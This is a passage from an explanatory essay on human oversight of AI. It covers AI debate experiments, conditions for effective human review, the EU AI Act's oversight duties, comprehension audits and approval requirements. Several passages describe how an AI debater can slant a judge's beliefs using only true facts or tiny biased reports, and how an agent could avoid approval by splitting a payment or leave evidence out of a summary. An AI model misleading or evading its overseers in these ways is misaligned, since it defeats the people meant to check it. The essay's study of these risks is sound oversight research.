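| Read a debate, then answered a related question | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Judged debates in groups, with a weighted vote | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The gains were statistically significant for people judging a debate alone and for groups using a weighted vote. Carro and colleagues write that the benefit carried over to related questions, but their test doesn't support this, since a gain of that size could easily be due to chance.

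The comparison with the single adviser is also weaker than it looks. The people who read a debate started with lower accuracy, so they had more room to improve. If the two groups had about 92 and 80 members, as the percentages suggest, the difference between their final scores could be due to chance too. The adviser also argued for the wrong claim half the time, so the experiment can't show whether debate beats open consultancy, the harder baseline that Recchia and colleagues used.

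Without debate, AI judges were much more accurate than people on these questions. GPT-5.2 was right 84.8% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4 85.3%. Debate raised GPT-5.2 to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell to 78.9%, though that drop may be due to chance. Someone who copied either model's first answer would have been right far more often than the people who read a debate. But copying works only when the model is honest and well informed, and debate is meant for cases where nobody can be sure of that. The results suggest that debate can help people abandon false beliefs, though after reading one they were still wrong about 42% of the time.

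Stronger AI systems may make the judge's task harder. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a study of four oversight games in which debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability between the AI system and its overseer. In all four games, success became less likely as the AI system's advantage grew.

### The right verdict from a slanted case

A judge can reach the right verdict and still form a false impression. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) gives the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. A debater can prove that it is, using only true evidence, while choosing evidence that suggests neglected maintenance caused the damage. Nobody asked the judge about the cause, but she may now believe it was neglect.

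The same thing could happen with a roof. Suppose the association's file contains 12 true facts, each of which shows that a repair is faulty. Six also suggest that the roofer rushed the job, and the other six suggest that the supplier sent bad slates. Alice needs only three facts to win, and picks three that point to the roofer. If each of these doubles the odds that he was to blame, a clerk who started at even odds would now put them at 8 to 1, a probability of about 89%. If the six facts about the supplier are equally strong, the full file would have left the clerk at even odds.

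Bob won't correct this, because he is arguing that the repair is sound and the facts about the supplier also show that it is faulty. The association could hold a separate debate about who was to blame, in which Bob would have a reason to bring up the supplier. But someone would first have to notice that the clerk had formed an opinion about blame, which she was never asked to judge.

Holland and colleagues prove that a debater in doubly-efficient debate can reveal information about a hidden fact through its reports and still win about as often. One debater, Alice, must report a probability at each step, and the other, Bob, can successfully challenge only reports that are clearly wrong. Alice can therefore shift every report slightly up or down, depending on the hidden fact. If each shift is Δ and the debate has *T* steps, the information the reports reveal grows at least in proportion to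 Δ²*T*, until they have revealed nearly everything about the fact.

The shifts have to be tiny. With *K* = 1, the theorem's safe range is below about 0.0004, so the proof guarantees a large effect only over millions of steps, ignoring constant factors. The theorem measures how much a judge could learn from the reports, but the researchers didn't test whether people would be misled. The example of choosing three facts about a roof is more worrying because it could work in a single paragraph.

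The paper's remedy is to let Bob object when Alice's recent reports lean consistently in one direction, even if no single report is wrong enough to challenge. In the paper's analysis, an honest Alice making a true claim still wins at least 60% of the time, while an Alice whose lean is large enough to detect wins less than 1% of the time. Checking a longer run of reports catches smaller leans but means more work for the judge. The remedy wouldn't catch the slanted case about the roof, because Alice's three facts are all accurate and the bias comes from the facts she left out.

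### Where the argument stops

Debate mainly reduces the work of following an argument. If the debaters are evenly matched, lies are easier to refute than to tell, and the judge is reliable about the final point, the clerk can check one step of the water calculation instead of all 1,024. That would help reviewers a great deal, since long and technical work is what they most often can't check. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) aims to reduce the same work through cooperation, with AI systems breaking a disagreement down into simpler points that a weaker judge can verify. But the judge may still be unable to verify a point as simple as "the valve was closed at 14:00".

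People still have to supply the facts the argument finally rests on, either by observing them or by installing something that records them. They also have to supply the values. In the holiday debate, Bob can show that an express passport takes two weeks, but that doesn't make Bali the better choice for a traveller who would rather see glaciers than beaches.

Debate can make a witness more useful by narrowing what she has to check. If two agents argue over a £1,400 repair bill and end up disagreeing only about the felt under the slates, the association's surveyor can lift a few slates and look at it, rather than inspecting the gutters, the chimney and every slate.

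## What makes a person's sign-off more than a formality?

Even a manager with the invoice, the photograph and plenty of time can't oversee a payment that will go out whatever she decides. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that people oversee an AI system effectively only if they meet four conditions:

- Causal power. They can change what the system does or what follows from it.
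- Epistemic access. They know enough about the situation to recognise a risk and to know what would reduce it.
- Self-control. They can choose any available action and carry it out. Someone who is exhausted, or whose work is too dull for anyone to keep paying attention, may lack this.
- Fitting intentions. They want to reduce the risks while giving proper weight to other people's interests.

On this account, power, knowledge and self-control make a person morally responsible for an outcome. An effective overseer is a morally responsible person who also has fitting intentions.

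Suppose two clinicians work with the same software. One approves treatment plans. The other, Bhatt's human thermometer, only tells the software whether the patient has a fever.

| Condition | Approving the plan | Reporting a fever |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | She can refuse the plan or change it | She supplies a reading, and the software decides what to do with it |
| Epistemic access | She needs the patient's history, the reasons for the plan and the alternatives | She can answer the question, but may not know what depends on it |
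| Self-control | She needs time and rest | She needs a few seconds of attention |
| Fitting intentions | She wants the patient to do well and has no target for fast approvals | She may want the same, but can act on it only by reading the thermometer carefully |

A clinician who takes a patient's temperature may be an excellent witness. If she carelessly misreads the thermometer, she is responsible for the wrong reading. But she isn't responsible for the drug the software then chooses if she could neither foresee nor prevent that choice.

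The clinician who approves plans can end up in much the same position. If the software starts the treatment after ten minutes whether or not she has replied, refusing is what Sterz and colleagues call a pseudo-option, a choice that makes no real difference. If she sees only a summary, she can refuse but may not know when she should. If she has to file a report only when she overrides the software, she has a reason to agree with it.

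Sterz and colleagues did not test whether meeting these conditions reduces harm. They also do not specify how much power or knowledge is enough, which depends on the setting. The condition about intentions seems the weakest. A clinician who resents the software and enjoys proving it wrong might catch more errors than a well-meaning colleague, though she might also reject more good plans.

### When only one button works

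Software can make a decision safer by removing bad options, but a person with only one option left isn't deciding anything. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, tested how removing options affects people's sense of responsibility. In their study, 274 people watched ten short videos of a delivery drone getting into trouble. Each time, they had seven seconds to choose an action or reject them all. Software greyed out the actions it judged unsafe, leaving six, four, two or one of the six available, depending on the group. The tenth flight always ended in a crash.

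People with one action left felt less responsible than those in the other groups, but they didn't hold the developer more responsible to make up for it. They also felt that they had known less and had done less to cause the crash. People with two actions felt about as responsible as people with six.

The experiment measured feelings about a simulated drone, so it can't show whom a court or the public would blame. The group with one action chose best, as we would expect when the software had removed the wrong answers. The groups with two, four or six actions did worse, and their results were about the same. In this experiment, people felt fully responsible only in groups that made worse decisions. Faas and colleagues therefore ask whether the law should require human oversight in cases where people add nothing to safety.

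In other cases, people may contribute to the decision. Sterz and colleagues describe software that proposes a set of answers guaranteed to include the right one with a chosen probability. If the set contains only one answer, the software decides. Otherwise, a person chooses from the set. On some tasks, this led to more accurate decisions than letting people choose from every possible answer, and people still had a real choice.

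### What Article 14 requires

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, makes some of these conditions legal duties for high-risk AI systems. Software that ranks job applicants for a housing association in the EU would be high-risk, but an agent that pays roofers probably wouldn't be.

The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires providers, the companies that develop such systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the provider must enable those people to:

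- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for unexpected behaviour
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the system's output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- bring it to a safe stop with a button or something similar

The last two duties concern causal power, and the duties of understanding and interpretation concern epistemic access. Sterz and colleagues note that the article hardly addresses intentions and covers the system's output but not its input. A clinician could interpret a recommendation correctly without knowing that the software had read another patient's blood test.

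The duty on automation bias is weak because it requires only awareness. The physicians in the Pakistani trial had training in AI, yet those who received some wrong suggestions still did worse. *Automation bias in the AI Act* criticises the law for focusing on providers and neglecting design and context as causes of bias. If a hospital gives its clinicians 30 seconds per plan, for example, a warning from the developer won't help much. The duty is also hard to enforce, since proving that bias affected a decision may require knowing what the right decision was.

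*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that traditional compliance tests can't easily cover a requirement for effective human oversight. An inspector can check that a stop button works by pressing it, but this won't show whether a tired clinician would press it in time.

The Act's text on the European Commission's *Article 26* page requires deployers, the organisations that use a system, to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Hallsworth is therefore partly wrong to object, in *Who wants to be the human in the loop?*, that the Act ignores whether overseers will have the skills, attention or motivation for the job. But a competent person can still lose concentration or interest. Hallsworth cites a survey of 1,488 workers in which a high degree of AI oversight was associated with 12% more mental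 fatigue, and he warns that overseers with too little to do get bored.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as software that picks a face out of a crowd. The deployer can't act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this rule in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. The exception can therefore remove the second check in some of the cases where people most need it, because a false match in these areas could lead to arrest or deportation.

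The second person needs to check separately, because someone who copies the first person's answer catches none of that person's mistakes. Requiring both to confirm also misses more true matches. If each person confirms 95% of true matches, two independent people both confirm only about 90%.

None of these duties applies yet, because the Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments that came into force in July 2026, postponed them. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the date for high-risk systems listed in Annex III of the Act moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that this list includes stand-alone systems in fields such as biometrics, employment and education. For high-risk AI built into products that EU safety law already covers, the date is 2 August 2028.

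### Can an oversight rule make things worse?

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, examined 41 policy documents from around the world and criticised their reliance on human oversight. As Sterz and colleagues summarise his criticism, there is little evidence that people can provide the oversight such rules require. Requiring it may therefore do harm by making a flawed system look acceptable. An official who would not let a faulty program decide who gets a benefit might allow it if a clerk had to approve each decision, even if the clerk approved nearly all of them.

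Green wants institutions to produce evidence that people can oversee a system before relying on them to do so. Human oversight is also an odd safeguard, because developers often promote AI as a way to avoid human error, and the same error-prone people then have to supervise it.

People sometimes catch a system's errors. In 2020, Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues studied call workers who decided which reports of child neglect or abuse to investigate. A fault had made some of the software's risk scores wrong, and the workers were less likely to follow those scores than the correct ones. They had information about the families that didn't come from the score.

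The power to stop a system is also useful when someone other than the overseer spots the error. If a tenant rings to complain that the agent has cancelled an urgent repair, somebody has to be able to reverse the decision. Repealing Article 14 because people are poor reviewers would remove the legal duty to make this possible.

The article's wording also partly answers Green's criticism. It presents oversight as a protection against risks that may remain after a provider has met the Act's other requirements, so a provider can't use a human reviewer as an excuse for ignoring those requirements. The criticism still applies to a system whose whole justification depends on the reviewer. Before an organisation deploys a system that it wouldn't use without human review, it should find out how many errors its reviewers catch.

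### Who takes the blame?

In a 2019 paper, Madeleine Clare Elish described the "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In an automated system, the nearest person can take the blame, which protects the technology and its makers, even if that person had little control over what happened.

One of Hallsworth's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. The autopilot cut out, and the pilots had to fly by hand at high altitude. They put the aircraft into a stall and misread their instruments. Hallsworth notes that they needed skills they hadn't used for years. A full account of the crash has to include both the pilots' serious mistakes and the automation that had let their skills fade.

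Bhatt goes further and claims that agents collect people's confirmations to protect developers from the consequences. He offers no evidence about developers' motives, but an approval button can protect a company whatever its reason for adding one.

The conditions Sterz and colleagues set out may offer a fairer way to assign moral responsibility. Several people can share it, though Sterz and colleagues warn that legal responsibility may differ. The table applies these conditions to a wrongly paid roofing bill.

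| What went wrong | Who had the power and knowledge to prevent it |
|---|---|
| The roofer lied about the felt, and nothing in the file contradicted him | The roofer |
| The agent had a high damp reading but left it out of its summary | The developer, if it knew or should have known that the agent did this |
| The manager saw the damp reading and paid without asking about it | The manager |
| The association required the manager to approve 100 bills an hour | The association, and the manager only to a small extent |

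Bhatt proposes that the developer should remain liable when an agent tries to shift responsibility by asking someone to confirm a decision. This would remove the incentive to add meaningless confirmations. But a court would have to establish why the agent asked, and making the developer liable for every confirmed decision would go too far, because the developer would be liable even when the manager ignored the damp reading. A rule based on what the person could see and change would be easier to defend.

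Such a rule would need records, and Bhatt would require agents to log whom they asked, what they asked and what they did with the answer. He would have auditors inspect these logs as they do financial records. For approvals, the log should also include the evidence on the screen and the time the person took. Otherwise, nobody could later tell whether the manager had ignored the damp reading or had never seen it.

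Bhatt also suggests a cap on the number of questions an agent can ask people per hour. If the manager can spend 20 minutes of each hour on approvals and a proper check takes four minutes, the cap should be five. The association would also have to decide what happens to the sixth request. The agent should hold the payment, because the cap would be dangerous if the agent could go ahead without approval once it had used up its questions.

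Bhatt's last remedy would protect people whom an agent profiles without their consent. Suppose an agent needs its user's Social Security number while the user is in a meeting. The agent might infer that his mother knows the number and answers her phone faster than he does, but she never agreed to deal with the agent or let it keep a profile of her. Bhatt wants people like her to be told what an agent has inferred about them and where it got the information, and to have the right to correct it, delete it or opt out. EU data protection law already requires notice when an organisation obtains personal data indirectly, but Bhatt says no law yet covers bystanders profiled by someone else's agent.

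He would also give paid workers a minimum rate of pay, the right to know that an agent is directing them, and the right to refuse unsafe or intrusive tasks. These rights would protect the people who supply observations, but they wouldn't make anyone's approval better informed.

### An oral exam for AI researchers

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, October 2026) proposes a direct test of whether people understand what they approve. The paper is about frontier AI companies, where AI now writes most of the code.

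Independent auditors would choose a piece of work, such as a change to how a company trains its models, and study the code, results and records. They would then call in the people responsible at short notice and question them for perhaps 90 minutes, as in a thesis defence. Those people could use AI tools to find and display their work but not to answer the questions.

The team would need to understand the design, the software and the process thoroughly, and know the findings and their analysis well. No single person would have to know everything, but someone on the team would have to be able to answer questions about each important aspect. Nobody would have to explain why a model behaves as it does, since researchers can't yet do that in general. The auditors would judge what the team understood when it approved the work, so learning the answers afterwards wouldn't count.

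The team would receive a pass, a conditional pass with a deadline to improve, or a failure. After a failure, the company would have to pause the release of every system that depends on the work, including internal releases, until the team had fixed the problem. After repeated failures, the whole unit would lose its authority to release anything, and the company would have to withdraw the affected releases. If the team didn't attend a meeting in time, the same restrictions would apply until it did, and an appeal wouldn't lift them.

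Auditors can't examine everything, so they would sample. If a share *f* of the work would fail, the probability that *n* random audits find at least one failure is

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

If the failure rate is 25%, 17 audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If the rate is 5%, that chance drops to 58%, and it takes 90 audits to reach 99%. Auditing is therefore good at detecting widespread ignorance but could easily miss one team that doesn't understand its work.

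Bodkin and colleagues argue that reviewers' attention is slipping, based on open-source AI projects on GitHub. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the number of human comments per thousand lines of code fell to 36% of its earlier level for changes with signs of AI use, and to 46% for the others. But regular contributors were also submitting more code, with a median increase of 183%. A reviewer who wrote the same number of comments on 2.83 times as much code would write about 35% as many per line. By this rough arithmetic, reviewers may be giving as much attention as before but spreading it over more code, which is still a concern because each line would get less.

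Bodkin and colleagues answer several objections to the audits. They rely on short notice and follow-up questions to prevent cramming. They would impose the consequences on the organisation and forbid it to punish individuals, to avoid creating new moral crumple zones. They concede that auditors who depend on a company for money or access may be lenient, and see mandatory audits by auditors the company can't choose as a strong protection.

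Another objection is that AI could review AI's work, so people wouldn't need to understand it. Bodkin and colleagues reply that nobody has shown AI review to be adequate, and that people should keep control until someone does. This is reasonable for systems that could do great damage, but it demands proof only of AI review, and nobody has shown that comprehension audits work either. The proposed pilot would involve at least 22 audits over three months, and Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that if it found few gaps, they couldn't tell whether the staff understood their work or the audits had missed the gaps.

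A person can also understand a piece of work without noticing what is wrong with it. A team could explain a training method in detail and still have chosen a bad one, and the audit's rules separate errors of scientific judgement from failures of understanding.

### What a signature is worth

*Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys what reviewers can inspect when AI systems do research. Of 24 systems, 83% had public code, but only 38% had public random seeds or records needed to reproduce a run. The survey also records where people intervened, which is useful, but a reader who knows that a person approved a result still doesn't know how well that person can tell sound work from unsound.

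Organisations could measure this and publish it with the approval. As with a witness's report, the value of an approval as evidence depends on how often the reviewer gives it in each case:

multiplier = share of good work she approves / share of bad work she approves

If someone approves everything, her approval multiplies the odds that a command is safe by 1, so it is a formality that provides no evidence. The testers in Anthropic's experiment approved 86.4% of the dangerous commands. Even if they had approved every harmless one, their approval would have multiplied the odds that a command was safe by only about 1.16.

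Suppose 50 of every 1,000 bills are false, and the association compares two managers.

| | Anna | Beth |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine bills approved | 99% | 90% |
| False bills approved | 80% | 15% |
| Multiplier | 1.24 | 6 |
| False bills among those approved | 4.1% | 0.9% |
| Genuine bills held up, per 1,000 bills | About 10 | 95 |

Beth's signature is worth much more, but she also delays payment to 95 honest roofers. The association needs both rates to decide whether this trade-off is acceptable. It would have to measure them again if the agent or the type of bill changed, since a manager who spots invented companies may not spot missing felt.

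### Competition and the leash

An organisation that makes human sign-off more than a formality will be slower than one that doesn't. In a talk called *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, argues that this difference in speed could push people out of important decisions even if AI systems reliably do what their owners intend. Once AI does nearly every job better than people, companies run by AI could make decisions faster and be easier to manage. Their competitors would have a strong reason to copy them, and Schulman thinks the same could happen to armies and governments.

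He mentions proposals to slow or pause AI development, or to avoid potentially dangerous kinds of training, such as training systems to pursue goals over long periods. He considers them all flawed and adds his own idea, which he also calls "deeply flawed". Developers would build AI systems that ask for a person's approval before any consequential action, such as making a large payment or firing someone. He calls this a leash, although the system itself would enforce it.

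The person would have to understand the reasons for the action she is approving and its benefits and drawbacks, not just click "OK". The system might therefore have to teach her the background and quiz her on it. Schulman thinks developers could start working on this kind of approval now, because an assistant that asks before spending money or sharing a password also protects its user against scams.

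Passing the quiz demands more than pressing a button, but the same system would write the lesson, the questions and the marking scheme, so a person could get full marks by learning a slanted account of the decision. Bodkin and colleagues avoid this problem by having independent auditors ask the questions, but their auditors examine a sample of past work and couldn't question someone before every decision.

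Schulman expects strong pressure to remove the requirement for human approval because it slows things down. Suppose a company's AI makes 200 consequential decisions a day, and a person needs half an hour to understand each one. The company would need 100 hours of review a day, or about 13 people working full-time, while a rival without the requirement would need none. The company could raise the threshold until only ten decisions a day counted as consequential, which would take one person five hours. But a system could then avoid asking for approval by splitting a £10,000 payment into twenty payments of £500, so the rule would have to treat related actions as one.

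A law that applied to every competitor would remove the advantage of dropping the leash, at least within one country. Bodkin and colleagues favour mandatory rules for their audits partly for this reason. Schulman thinks the leash's most serious flaw comes from regulation, because each profession would press the government to stop AI from doing its work. For example, he says New York's subway trains still have conductors because their union lobbied for them. Lawmakers could reduce this risk by limiting the rule to decisions that can do serious harm and making it expire unless renewed, but people whose jobs depended on it would lobby for renewal.
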